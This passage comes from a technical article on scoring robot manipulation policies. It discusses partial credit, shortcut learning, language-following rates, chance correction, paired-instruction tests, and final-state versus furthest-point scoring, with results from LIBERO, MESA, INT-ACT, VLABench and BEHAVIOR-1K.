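The same paper uses a more precise rule in its tests on a Franka robot arm. In three tasks, there are three objects on the table, and the robot has to move one onto a plate, knock one over, or cover one with a towel. An unfinished trial earns half a point if the first object the robot touches is the one in the instruction. In the towel task, the rule applies to the first object the robot touches with the towel. A robot that touches the wrong object first and then corrects itself gets no half point, but can still earn the full point by finishing the task.

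With three objects, each named equally often in the instructions, a policy that ignores the instruction touches the right object first in a third of trials on average. It scores 16.7% if it never finishes those trials and 33.3% if it always finishes them, both lower than with two objects. A policy that always touches the right object first but never finishes scores 50% with either two or three objects.

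These levels help interpret the results for Diffusion Policy, which learns a policy from scratch using demonstrations of the new task. The paper tests two versions of it on the three tasks, in familiar conditions and with changes such as new objects. All 12 results are between 8.3% and 33.3%, so none is higher than a policy could earn by ignoring the instruction. The same two versions scored between 80% and 100% in familiar conditions on the three tasks with only one instruction, so general clumsiness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

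OpenVLA's own score on the towel task, 50% over 12 trials in familiar conditions, is harder to interpret. It could have finished six trials and gone to the wrong object in the other six, or touched the right object first in all 12 and never covered it. Octo scored 91.7% on the same task, so it went to the right object in at least 11 of the 12 trials.

### How a policy finds the right object without the instruction

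A policy can reach the right object without using the instruction, by chance or by a shortcut learned in training, which is some other cue that leads to the right object in some tests. If the mug stood on the left in every demonstration, the policy can find it by moving left. If most demonstrations involved a red can, heading for the red can will often be correct. A table with only one carrot and one plate also makes the task easy to guess, because there is little else to do.

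The demonstrations recorded at OpenVLA's sink contained a shortcut of this kind. Each began with the gripper directly above the target object, so a policy could learn to reach down and grasp whatever was below. The evaluators removed this cue in 16 of the 17 tasks by starting the arm from a fixed position.

The cluttered eggplant task left another possible shortcut. People had demonstrated only seven tasks at this sink, one of which was putting an eggplant in a pot, and the evaluators never asked for any other object in this test. A policy that always moved towards the eggplant would earn at least 5 out of 10. So would a policy that always moved towards the corn in the corn task, which also has only one instruction.

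Ordinary training does little to discourage shortcuts when each scene nearly always comes with the same task. *APT* (2026), which proposes a different training method, shows this with a short calculation. Let v be the picture, ℓ the instruction and a the action. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so H(a | v) is the uncertainty about the action for someone who has seen only the picture. Then

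H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The instruction can't help predict the action by more than the uncertainty that remains about the instruction once the picture is known. If people recorded only one task in each scene, that uncertainty is zero, and a policy that ignores the instruction can do just as well in training as one that uses it. If a scene has 20 demonstrations of one task and one each of two others, the limit is about 0.53 bits, compared with 1.58 bits if all three tasks are equally common.

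Robot training data often lacks variety in its instructions too. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of VLA training datasets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique.

### Removing the instruction

The simplest way to look for shortcuts is to remove the instruction. Several groups have done this on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark whose tasks are grouped into suites. LIBERO makes shortcuts easy because, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO*, its test tasks differ from its training tasks only by tiny changes in where the objects start.

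Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested three VLAs that had already been trained on LIBERO. One was OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA. These are the success rates on two of the suites, with and without the instruction:

| Model | Object suite, with | Object suite, without | Goal suite, with | Goal suite, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.4% | 98.2% | 97.9% | 10.0% |
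| π0 | 98.8% | 26.8% | 95.8% | 3.4% |
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 56.6% | 98.0% | 10.2% |

OpenVLA-OFT did just as well on the Object suite without being told what to pick up. Giving a point for approaching the right object would not have revealed this, because the robot approached the right object and finished the task almost every time.

The Goal suite has ten tasks in one fixed scene, so the picture doesn't show which task to do. A robot that always did the same task would succeed 10% of the time, which is almost exactly what OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 scored without instructions.

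In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with blank instructions and also found almost no change for OpenVLA-OFT on the Object suite. The two papers report different results on the other suites. Fei and colleagues report a significant drop only on the suite of long tasks, where Fang and colleagues found a fairly small drop, from 94.5% to 85.0%.

Shortcuts can also be useful outside LIBERO. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without any instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions.

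A policy that succeeds without an instruction might still follow one when given it. To find out, evaluators have to instruct the policy to do something different.

### Asking for a different object

Fang and colleagues also wrote new instructions for LIBERO's familiar scenes. The new tasks were all possible, but the models had seen few or no demonstrations of them in those scenes. The table gives averages over 50 such tasks. A touch counts if the gripper contacts the object at any point in the trial.

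| Model | Touched the named object | Finished the named task | Touched the habitual object | Finished the habitual task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

All three models touched the habitual object in most trials, although the instruction specified something else, and OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 usually went on to finish the habitual task. With half a point for touching the right object, π0.5 would score 22 out of 100 on the new instructions. If an evaluator scored the same trials as though the instruction had specified the habitual task, π0.5 would score 63.

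Other objects in the scene also affect these scores. For one group of tasks, Fang and colleagues removed the habitual object and kept the new instructions. On average, the three models went from touching the named object in 39.0% of trials to 64.4%, and from finishing the task in 20.0% to 40.0%. Removing a distractor can therefore raise approach points without changing the policy.

The score also depends on whether any touch counts or only the first. In that group of tasks, with the habitual object still present, π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of trials and the habitual one in 37.1%. These add up to more than 100%, so it touched both in at least 8% of trials. OpenVLA's first-contact rule would give no half point if the robot touched the habitual object first and then failed to finish the task.

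The habit also appeared on a real robot. Fang and colleagues placed three identical white cups in a row and trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup, but only one each for the left and right cups. The robot touched the left cup in 2 of 10 trials when asked for it, and the right cup in 3 of 10. A robot choosing at random would touch the requested cup about one time in three. These samples are small, but they suggest that a habit can push a policy's score below chance when the instruction names a less familiar object.

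A more varied set of demonstrations can weaken such habits. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained π0 on a real robot with two cameras. One object always appeared from the first camera's viewpoint and another from the second's, each with its own instruction. When the researchers swapped the viewpoints, the robot often did the task associated with the viewpoint instead of the one it was given. It succeeded in 20% of trials, and people rated its reliance on the viewpoint at 0.6 on a scale where 0 means none.

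The researchers then added demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints, so the viewpoint no longer identified the task. The test still used the first two objects, but the rating fell to 0 and the success rate rose to 75%.

### Moving the object

A policy can also respond to the instruction without locating the object. It may have learned to associate "butter" with one place on the table and "soup" with another. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this habit from doing the same thing in a familiar scene.

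They tested six VLAs on five tasks from LIBERO's Object suite and recorded where the gripper first closed. In one test, they kept the instruction and swapped the named object with another one. In the other, they kept the scene but used the instruction for a different object, which was not where it had been in its own training demonstrations. A policy that located the named object in the image would go to that object in both tests.

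| Model | Object moved: closed at its old place | Object moved: closed on the object | New instruction: closed at the original task's place | New instruction: closed at the named object's old place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 of 100 | 0 | 100 of 100 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 of 100 | 0 | 100 of 100 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 of 200 | 0 | 167 of 200 | 30 |
| π0-FAST | 199 of 200 | 0 | 3 of 200 | 191 |
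| π0 | 197 of 200 | 0 | 0 of 200 | 197 |
| π0.5 | 121 of 200 | 42 | 36 of 200 | 157 |

When an object was moved, five of the six models went to its old place almost every time. Only π0.5 ever closed the gripper on the moved object. It did so in 42 trials, and in 14 of them the object was in a place the model had learned for other tasks.

When given new instructions, OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA moved the gripper to the same place as before, and SmolVLA usually did too. The three π models nearly always changed direction, but they moved the gripper to where the newly named object had been in training. Across all six models, the gripper first closed on the requested object in only 2 of 1,000 trials with new instructions.

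A model that goes to the wrong place may still be able to locate the object. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that when an object was moved, the part of π0.5 that processes the object's name responded to the new position. They then blocked the direct route by which the instruction influences movement, leaving only the route through the image. In 200 trials with moved objects, π0.5 closed on the object 64 times, up from 29 without the block, by a stricter count that excludes doubtful cases. When they blocked the route through the image instead, it never closed on the object. With objects in their usual places, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials.

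How far the object is moved also matters. In another test, the researchers moved objects and left their old places empty. π0-FAST reached the object in 80% of trials when it was less than 20 cm from its old place, but in only 3% when it was more than 30 cm away. π0.5 fell from 100% to 24% over the same distances. A robot that heads for the old place can apparently correct its movement if the object is close by, so a small change in position is a weak test of whether a policy is looking for the object.

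These findings come mostly from models trained on LIBERO's narrow demonstrations. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) checked five simulated benchmarks for shortcuts and other weaknesses, and LIBERO was one of two that failed several checks. Models with more varied training may rely on shortcuts less. But *RoboFollow* (2026), which tests instruction following in scenes designed to make the instruction necessary, also reports sharp drops in performance after minimal changes to the scene or the wording.

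### What paired instructions rule out

OpenVLA's language tasks arguably already guard against the simplest shortcut. A policy that does the same thing whatever the instruction says can't score more than 5 out of 10, except through lucky variation between trials. OpenVLA-OFT's behaviour on LIBERO would have been obvious in such a test. The original OpenVLA and RT-2-X scored between 7.5 and 10, which is strong evidence that they used the instruction.

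Pairing instructions, one for each object, won't expose a policy that has learned where each object usually is if both objects are in those places, because the policy will go to the right one every time. In the new-instruction test by Zhang, Li and colleagues, π0 changed direction when the instruction changed, and it failed only because the objects were not in their usual places.

Learned object positions seem unlikely to explain OpenVLA's results at the sink. The seven tasks demonstrated there did not include cheese, chili peppers or red bottles, so the model had little opportunity to learn where they usually stood. The evaluators also used five starting arrangements. This argument is weaker for a test whose objects and positions both come from the training data.

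The reply also does not apply to the two approach-credit tasks that have only one instruction. The eggplant and corn scores could include points earned through habitual movements, and the published totals do not show how many.

### When approach points are useful

Credit for approaching the right object is most useful when a policy picks that object but fails to grasp it. One of OpenVLA's pass-or-fail tasks was to lift a roll of white tape. Most policies had trouble with its ring shape and often moved the gripper straight into the middle. RT-2-X and Octo scored 0 out of 10, OpenVLA scored 1 and RT-1-X scored 3. Credit for the approach would have separated trials in which the robot reached the tape from those in which it never went near the tape.

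In other tests, choosing the object is the main difficulty. *Correcting Where, Preserving How* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed one part of a familiar LIBERO task at a time. Changing which object the robot had to handle reduced π0.5's success rate from 94.0% to 25.0%, and OpenVLA-OFT's from 97.6% to 1.5%. The paper then introduces a system that moves the gripper to a familiar position near the correct object and lets the same policy take over.

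This system raised success rates on changed tasks by up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation and 75 points on a real robot. The policies evidently still had much of the skill needed to handle the objects once the robot was in the right place. The system also helps with carrying and releasing objects, so choosing the right object more often doesn't account for all of the improvement.

Even a high score for approaching the right object may be weak evidence that a policy follows instructions. In one LIBERO suite with moved objects, Zhang, Li and colleagues found that SmolVLA first closed its gripper on the right object in 88.8% of trials but never finished the task. Pass-or-fail scoring gives it 0, while half credit for reaching the object gives it 44 out of 100. The 44 points correctly reflect that the robot usually reached the object, but most of them probably had little to do with the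 instruction. When the researchers changed the instruction instead of the positions, SmolVLA reached the right object in only 14.5% of trials, averaged over three suites.

Approach points are evidence of instruction following only if the correct object depends on the instruction. If every task uses the same cup and the instruction only changes whether it goes on a plate, in a basket or on top of another cup, moving towards the cup is always correct, and a policy that ignored the destination would still earn every approach point. A half point for moving towards the correct destination while holding the cup would test the part of the instruction that changes.

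## Scoring the choice of object separately from the handling

An evaluator can report two numbers for the same trials, usually a language-following rate, which is how often the robot chose the object or task named in the instruction, and a success rate, which is how often it finished the task. If OpenVLA's developers had published both for the cup task, readers would know whether RT-1-X usually went to the wrong cup or usually fumbled the right one. Following rates from different papers are often not comparable, however, because research groups detect the robot's choice in different ways.

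### π0.5's test with five objects

Black and colleagues reported this pair of numbers for π0.5, alongside the progress scores for household tasks. In each trial, the robot was in a kitchen scene that was not in its training data, with five objects in front of it and an instruction to move one of them. The team used three sets of objects:

| Kinds of object | Objects | Destination |
| --- | --- | --- |
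| Seen in training | Tongs, wooden serving spoon, can opener, scissors, small mustard | Drawer |
| Seen in training | Cup, bowl, plate, plastic spoon, cutting board | Sink |
| Not seen in training | Funnel, pill bottle, grill lighter, lighter, safety goggles | Drawer |

The language-following rate is the share of trials in which the robot selected the correct object, and the success rate is the share in which it also put that object in the right place. The evaluators placed the requested object farther away than the other four, so that a policy unable to interpret the instruction would choose correctly only about 20% of the time.

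The results appear as charts, with no percentages in the text. The team trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, using the same number of training examples each time. Both rates rose with the number of locations, and they rose faster for familiar kinds of object. The full π0.5 chose the right object slightly more often than an improved version of π0 trained only on robot actions, and much more often than the original π0.

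Dividing a policy's success rate by its following rate gives the share of trials with a correct choice in which the robot went on to finish the task. Suppose one policy chooses correctly in 80% of trials and succeeds in 60%, while another chooses correctly in 60% and succeeds in 54%. The first finishes 75% of the trials in which it chose correctly, and the second finishes 90%. More training on instructions would probably help the second policy, because it already handles objects well.

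### The loss that task progress didn't show

π0.5's training data includes material from the web, such as captioned images, questions about images, and pictures with the objects marked. To find out what this material contributes, Black and colleagues trained a version without it. In mock homes, they gave each version ten trials on each of the four household tasks, and the average progress scores did not differ significantly. In the language-following test, the version without web data did significantly worse on unseen kinds of object. Removing the data from other robots significantly lowered the results of both tests.

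The household rubrics are a weak test of object recognition because the robot seldom has to choose between objects. All four dishes go in the sink, and the laundry and drawer tasks each involve a single item.

Averaging over tasks also hid part of the loss. According to the paper's appendix, scores on the drawer task dropped substantially without web data, while scores on the dishes task held up. Black and colleagues attribute this to the very wide range of objects that might need to go in a drawer. The average covers four tasks, so a hypothetical 24-point drop on the drawer task alone would lower it by only six points. With 40 trials per policy, a difference that small is hard to distinguish from chance.

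In a separate experiment on the same four tasks, a model trained without web data chose each sub-step, such as picking up a plate, and the full π0.5 carried it out. This combination had significantly lower progress scores than the full π0.5 alone, so the earlier result is weak evidence that web data makes no difference to household tasks. The language-following test showed the effect of removing web data more clearly because it required a choice between five unfamiliar objects.

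### Counting the wrong tasks that a robot completes

In simulation, software can check which task the robot completed, even if it was the wrong one. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, base their following rate on this. They build each scene with several possible combinations of object and destination, so that the picture doesn't give the task away. The software lists other tasks that the robot could do in the scene and records when a failed trial completes one of them. The language-following rate is

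L = S ÷ (S + D)

where S is the success rate and D is the share of trials in which the robot completed one of the distractor tasks instead.

Suppose the instruction is to put an apple on a plate, and the scene also contains a lemon and a bowl. In 100 trials, the robot puts the apple on the plate 40 times, puts the lemon in the bowl 10 times and completes nothing in the other 50. L counts only the 50 trials in which the robot completed a task, so it is 40 ÷ 50, or 80%. A robot that completed the right task four times, the wrong one once and nothing in the other 95 trials would also have an L of 80%.

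The size of this omitted group can be calculated from the published figures, because S ÷ L is the share of trials in which the robot completed any listed task. The values for D and "neither" below come from this calculation, which assumes that L pools all trials in each group of tasks. PG-FM is nearly the same model as π0 but lacks π0's earlier training on robot data. GPT-6.1-Sol is a general-purpose language model that controls the robot by calling software tools and had no training on the benchmark.

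| Model | Tasks | Right task (S) | Wrong task (D) | Neither | L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PG-FM | Familiar, one arm | 30.7% | 8% | 62% | 80.0% |
| π0 | Familiar, one arm | 43.1% | 11% | 46% | 79.7% |
| π0.5 | Familiar, one arm | 62.8% | 9% | 28% | 87.6% |
| π0.5 | Unseen kinds of object, two arms | 18.6% | 46% | 35% | 28.7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Unseen kinds of object, two arms | 52.4% | 14% | 34% | 79.5% |

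On familiar tasks, PG-FM and π0 have almost the same L, although π0 succeeds much more often. In the tests with unseen kinds of object, π0.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol each completed some task in about 65% of trials. Nearly all the difference in their success rates comes from which task they completed. A success rate alone would have made π0.5 look much clumsier than it was. (GPT-6.1-Sol had only 10 trials per task, compared with 50 for the other models.)

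Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge that trials in which the robot completes neither task are ambiguous, because it may have dropped either the right object or the wrong one. L also seems to miss some wrong choices that the robot carried out. The distractor tasks come from pairs of distractor objects, so putting the apple in the bowl may count as completing neither task.

L can also be misleading when one object is harder to handle than the other. Suppose a policy ignores the instruction and goes to a ball or a block equally often. It finishes the task in 20% of the trials where it goes to the ball and 60% of those where it goes to the block. If every instruction names the ball, S is 10% and D is 30%, so L is 25%. If every instruction names the block, L is 75%, even though the policy chooses objects the same way. Naming each object equally often makes L 50%.

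This may affect MESA's results for unseen kinds of object. The requested object is unfamiliar, but the scenes also include objects that the robot has practised moving. Wilcox and colleagues attribute the low L in these tests to difficulty connecting words with new objects, but difficulty gripping those objects could also contribute.

### Coming near the right object

Other benchmarks give credit for a choice much earlier in the trial. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, introduced INT-ACT, a set of 50 simulated tasks, and measured what they call intention. A trial counts if the gripper comes within a small radius of the correct object at any moment. They also record whether the robot ever grasps that object and whether it finishes the task. The table gives averages over the whole set, with 72 trials per task:

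| Model | Came near the right object | Grasped it | Finished the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0 without earlier robot training | 89.5% | 66.7% | 48.9% |
| Magma | 85.4% | 46.5% | 21.6% |
| π0 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6% | 41.3% | 21.5% |
| Octo Base | 41.5% | 14.1% | 2.4% |
| Octo Small | 31.5% | 13.9% | 1.6% |

Magma and SpatialVLA completed their tasks equally often, but Magma reached the right object much more often and failed in more trials after reaching it. These results would lead a researcher working on Magma to concentrate on grasping and placing.

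Fang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that VLAs generally interpret the task correctly but fail to carry it out. The evidence for correct interpretation is weaker than the percentages suggest. The scenes in the benchmark they extended contain only the object to pick up and its destination, so a policy can reach the right object without being able to match it to its name.

The harder scenes include other objects, and some instructions describe the target indirectly. One asks for a rabbit's favourite vegetable, meaning a carrot, with a toy rabbit on the table. π0's intention score stayed above 80% with either change alone but fell to 38.9% with both. The combination also lowered Magma's score to 55.6% and SpatialVLA's to 50.8%. When an orange was beside a carton of orange juice and the instruction described the juice indirectly, all the models often moved the wrong object.

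A robot can also fail to approach the right object for reasons unrelated to recognising it. SpatialVLA came near the right object in 100% of the original trials but in only 42.5% when the destination was unfamiliar, such as a keyboard instead of a plate, even though the object to pick up was still familiar. The low score could reflect confusion about the whole scene or instruction rather than a wrong choice of object.

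### Intention and progress in VLABench

VLABench, another simulated benchmark, originally combined choice and handling in one progress score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *VLABench*, give this formula:

progress = 0.2 × (correct choices ÷ N) + 0.8 × (steps done ÷ M)

N is the number of objects and containers the robot should choose, and M is the number of steps in the task. For example, a task with one toy and one box might have two steps, picking up the toy and placing it in the box. A robot that picks up the right toy but drops it has made one of two choices and completed one of two steps, so it gets 10 points for the choice and 40 for the step, or 50 out of 100. A robot that chooses everything correctly but completes no steps gets at most 20 points.

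Later papers report a separate intention score for VLABench as well. *UNITAS* (2026), which introduces a model of the same name, gives these results for tasks similar to the training data:

| Model | Success | Progress | Intention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X-VLA | 40.0 | 66.5 | 88.0 |
| π0 | 47.0 | 62.7 | 67.8 |
| π0-FAST | 56.2 | 66.8 | 72.4 |
| π0.5 | 65.4 | 77.8 | 80.4 |
| UNITAS | 75.1 | 85.6 | 82.3 |

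X-VLA has the highest intention score and the lowest success rate. Its progress score is close to π0-FAST's, although the two models differ by about 16 points on each of the other measures. Averaged over five kinds of test, X-VLA and π0 both have a success rate of 29.4%, but X-VLA's intention score is 70.2 and π0's is 55.0.

The intention score depends on which objects the software treats as targets and on a distance rule. *One View, One Action* (2026) warns that on two tasks, selecting a chemistry tube and selecting a toy, the targets and distance rule don't fully match the conditions for success. It advises against using the intention score alone to judge whether a policy understood the target. X-VLA's score is therefore not enough to conclude that it understands instructions best and only needs better motor control.

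### Marking the step that depends on the instruction

Evaluators can keep an ordinary list of stages and mark the stage that the robot can't get right without the instruction. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this in *FineVLA*, in tests on a real two-armed robot. Each task has a pair of instructions for the same objects in nearly the same arrangement, and each instruction gets ten trials. Completed steps earn equal points, up to 100 for the whole task.

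The researchers trained one policy on short instructions and others on mixtures that included detailed descriptions of the movement. The table compares the policy trained only on short instructions with the one trained on an equal mixture:

| Pair of instructions | Marked step | Points for that step | Short only | Equal mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put the red or blue pen in the cup | Identifying the right colour | 20 | 22 | 40 |
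| Put the lying or standing pen in the box | Identifying the right pose | 20 | 24 | 47 |
| Grasp the block from above or from the right | Approaching from that direction | 20 | 60 | 78 |
| Turn the pen clockwise or anticlockwise | Turning it that way | 33 | 76 | 86 |
| Use the right hand and right bowl, or the left hand and left bowl | Selecting the right arm | 20 | 60 | 64 |

The marks show which step to examine, but the main results give only total scores, which, like OpenVLA's half points, don't separate choosing an object from handling it. A score of 22 on the colour task could come from choosing the right pen and finishing the task in 22% of trials, or from choosing the right pen almost every time and then doing almost nothing else. Hu and colleagues interpret the 18-point gain as better compliance with the instruction. They may be right, and publishing the success rate for the marked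 step would show whether they are.

The turning task shows how much credit a policy can earn from the steps before and after the marked one. Its three steps are grasping the pen, turning it and letting go. A policy that handles the pen perfectly but always turns it clockwise gets 100 in half the trials. In the other half it gets 33 for the grasp, or 67 if the evaluator also gives points for letting go, so its average would be 67 or 83. The policy trained on short instructions scored 76, within that range, and the equal mixture scored 86, slightly above it.

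Another option is to devote whole groups of tasks to instruction following. Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, reserve 20 of 100 points for these tasks in a test on a real two-armed robot. The robot can earn 10 points for stacking cups in a given colour order, 6.5 for distinguishing assorted objects and containers, and 3.5 for following directions such as left and right.

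These points still depend on handling. Dream-1, a model that predicts both video and actions, got all 6.5 points for the assorted objects but only 1 of 10 for stacking cups by colour. It also scored 0 out of 4 for stacking upward-facing cups, a task where colour didn't matter. Its low score for colour order may come largely from trouble stacking cups. Recording which cup the robot reached for would help to separate errors in choosing a cup from errors in stacking it.

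### What counts as a choice

Suppose the instruction names the scissors. The gripper passes close to the scissors, touches the tongs and pushes them aside, then picks up the scissors and drops them on the floor. Published measures would record this trial in different ways:

| Measure | Result for this trial |
| --- | --- |
| Near the named object at any moment (INT-ACT's intention) | Correct |
| Named object touched first (OpenVLA's Franka tests) | Incorrect |
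| Named object grasped at any moment (INT-ACT's grasp rate) | Correct |
| Any other object moved (INT-ACT's wrong-object attempts) | Wrong-object attempt |
| Named task or distractor task completed (MESA's L) | Left out |

Scoring the choice of object before the robot grasps anything gives credit for correct choices that the robot fails to carry out, but it also gives credit for accidents. A gripper that sweeps low over the whole table would count as correct under INT-ACT's rule for any instruction, because it comes near every object. Waiting until the robot grasps something excludes most of these accidents. It also excludes trials in which the robot repeatedly reaches for the right object but can't close its gripper around it, which a separate score for choice is meant to identify.

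A first-contact rule penalises a robot that bumps into another object on the way to the right one. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) offers a useful addition by measuring how much the other objects move, separately from progress with the target. A small nudge then counts for less than carrying the wrong object across the table.

Human evaluators face a similar problem when a rubric describes something they can't see. Hu and colleagues include identifying the correct colour as a step before reaching, but the evaluator can only infer this from where the arm goes, and the arm may change direction. A workable rule might count the first object the gripper closes on as the robot's choice, with a separate category for trials in which it closes on nothing. Reporting the size of that category would show how much of the data the instruction-following rate leaves out.

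### Correcting for chance

A following rate of 60% is much better evidence with five objects than with two. One simple correction measures how far the rate has moved from chance towards a perfect score:

corrected rate = (F − c) ÷ (1 − c)

The corrected following rate is (F − c)/(1 − c), where F is the following rate and c is the rate expected from guessing. With five objects, c is 0.2, so a following rate of 60% is corrected to 50%. With two objects, c is 0.5, so the same 60% is corrected to 20%. A corrected rate of 0 means the model did no better than guessing.

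The correction assumes that a policy without the instruction would choose each object equally often, but real policies have biases, and some objects are easier to reach. In π0.5's test, a policy that always took the nearest object would score 0, well below the 20% expected from guessing, while one that always took the farthest would score 100% without using the instruction. The 20% baseline is therefore only approximate, though the arrangement is probably a good safeguard because there is no obvious reason for a policy to learn to prefer distant objects.

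The chance level for MESA's L depends on the scene. If four tasks are possible and equally easy, a policy that picks one at random will have an L of 25%. If two of the four are much easier than the others, its L will depend on which task the instruction names. No correction for chance helps in INT-ACT's simplest scenes, where there is only one object to pick up.

Running the same scenes with a blank instruction, as in the LIBERO tests, gives a more realistic baseline than a chance rate calculated from the number of objects. If the robot picks up the scissors in 70% of those trials, a rate of 75% when the instruction names the scissors is weak evidence that the instruction affected its choice. But a blank instruction is unusual input for the policy and could make it behave strangely.

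### Changing only the instruction

The most direct test keeps the scene fixed, changes the instruction and checks whether the robot's choice changes with it. Suppose a red pen and a blue pen are on the table. The robot takes the red pen in 80% of trials when told to take the red one, and in 60% when told to take the blue one. The instruction changed how often it took the red pen by only 20 percentage points, so the 80% figure alone would overstate how well the robot follows instructions.

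Most of the tests above don't make exactly this comparison. Black and colleagues put the requested object farthest away, so asking for a different object means rearranging the scene. Wilcox and colleagues use a new scene for each trial, which prevents a policy from memorising scenes but means that no scene is tested with two instructions. OpenVLA's paired prompts and Hu and colleagues' paired instructions come much closer. A simulator can make the comparison more exact by restoring every object to the same position.

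If the robot takes the requested pen under both instructions, the pair of trials counts as a correct switch. A policy that always takes the same pen never makes a correct switch, and one that chooses at random makes one in a quarter of pairs. Repeating one of the instructions also helps, because policies often vary a little between identical trials. If the choice changes as often between two identical instructions as between two different ones, the wording is probably not the cause.

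A correct switch shows that the wording affected the choice, but not necessarily through the word the evaluator meant to test. *FineVLA*'s arm task pairs the right hand with the right bowl in one instruction and the left hand with the left bowl in the other. A policy could choose its arm from the word before "bowl" and switch arms correctly every time.

Hu and colleagues also tested a combination that was not in the training data, using the left hand to put the block in the right bowl. The policy trained on short instructions scored 0, despite scoring 60 on the familiar combinations. Under the published rubric, selecting the left arm earns 20 points in a trial, so this policy never selected it. The best policy scored 10, so it selected the left arm in at most half of the trials.

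## Undone steps, retries and damage

A rubric needs rules for undone steps, repeated attempts and damage, because a list of stages and points doesn't specify how to score them. For example, a robot might carry the right object to the right place and then knock it down, need six attempts, or break a plate on the way.

### The furthest point and the final state

Suppose a robot has to put three cups in a cupboard, and each cup is worth a third of the points. It puts two away. While reaching in with the third, it knocks one of the first two back onto the counter and drops the third. Then time runs out.

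| Moment in the trial | Cups in the cupboard | Score at that moment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the first cup | 1 | 33 |
| After the second cup | 2 | 67 |
| At the end | 1 | 33 |

This trial scores 67 if the evaluator uses the furthest point reached and 33 if they use the final state. RoboArena, a distributed real-robot evaluation, and the zipper and dropper rubrics described earlier all use the furthest point. *UMI-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of tabletop tasks on real robots, normally gives credit only for the final stable state.

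Scoring the final state is usually closer to what people want from the robot, because that is the result they are left with. But the final state does not show some useful actions. If a robot opens a fridge, fails to get the milk out and closes the door, the kitchen looks the same as before. Scoring the furthest point reached better shows what a policy can do, since a robot that has put two cups away is evidently able to do so. However, it can also reward luck, such as when a cup balances on the edge of the shelf for an instant.

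An evaluator can make this choice separately for each condition. The goals in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) combine end-state conditions with "once" clauses, which only need to be met at some point, and "hold-for" clauses, which must stay true for a set time. For example, a "once" clause suits pressing a doorbell, and an end-state condition suits placing a cup on a shelf.

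Evaluations can also report lost progress as a separate result. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), a toolkit for assessing recordings of robots, reports the share of trials that reached 25%, 50% and 75% progress, and measures how well the robot recovered after its largest loss of progress. In the cup trial, that loss is 33 points, and the robot recovered none of it. The recovery measure covers only trials with a loss, so it may depend on very few trials for a policy that rarely loses progress.

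The same choice arises for the success rate, as the different rules of *F4R* and *SOLE-R1* showed. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) counts a trial as successful if the goal holds at any moment, and calls this the standard convention. A paper can therefore easily report a success rate that ignores later mistakes alongside a progress score that reflects them.

### How BEHAVIOR-1K calculates its Q-score

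BEHAVIOR-1K is a collection of 1,000 simulated household activities. Its best-known partial-credit measure, the Q-score, is calculated from the final state. Each task's goal is a list of predicates, which are logical statements about objects. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kitchen-tidying task with four predicates, one for each of three appliances being inside the cabinet and one for the cabinet being closed.

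When the trial ends, the simulator checks whether each statement is true. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* for 2025 give the formula:

Q = statements true at the end ÷ all statements in the goal

A robot that puts all three appliances in the cabinet but leaves it open makes three of the four statements true and scores 75 out of 100. Success requires all four to be true, so the trial counts as a failure. Closing the cabinet adds as many points as moving an appliance, and a robot holding the last appliance in front of the cabinet gets no credit for picking it up.

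Some goals can be met in more than one way. BEHAVIOR's *Metrics* page gives the example of putting either one apple or two pears on a table. The simulator calculates how much of each option has been met and keeps the highest share. One pear on the table meets none of the apple option and half of the pear option, so the robot scores 50.

The 2025 challenge ranked teams by their average Q-score over 50 tasks, with ten trials per task. These are the results in percent for the top four teams, from the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*:

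| Team | Success, public tests | Q-score, public tests | Success, held-out tests | Q-score, held-out tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot Learning Collective | 11.2 | 26.1 | 12.4 | 26.0 |
| Comet | 14.4 | 18.3 | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| SimpleAI Robot | 14.0 | 19.4 | 10.8 | 15.9 |
| The North Star | 12.8 | 17.0 | 7.6 | 12.0 |

In the public tests, the winner had the highest Q-score but the lowest success rate of the four. Because every successful trial earns full marks, the earlier formula can be used to calculate the average score of the failed trials, which was about 17 for Robot Learning Collective and 5 for Comet. In the held-out tests, both teams averaged about 16 on failed trials. The organisers prefer the Q-score because it is smoother than a pass-or-fail rate and, in their view, more reliable for comparing policies. A pass-or-fail score would not count any progress the robots made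 in the more than 85% of trials that they failed.

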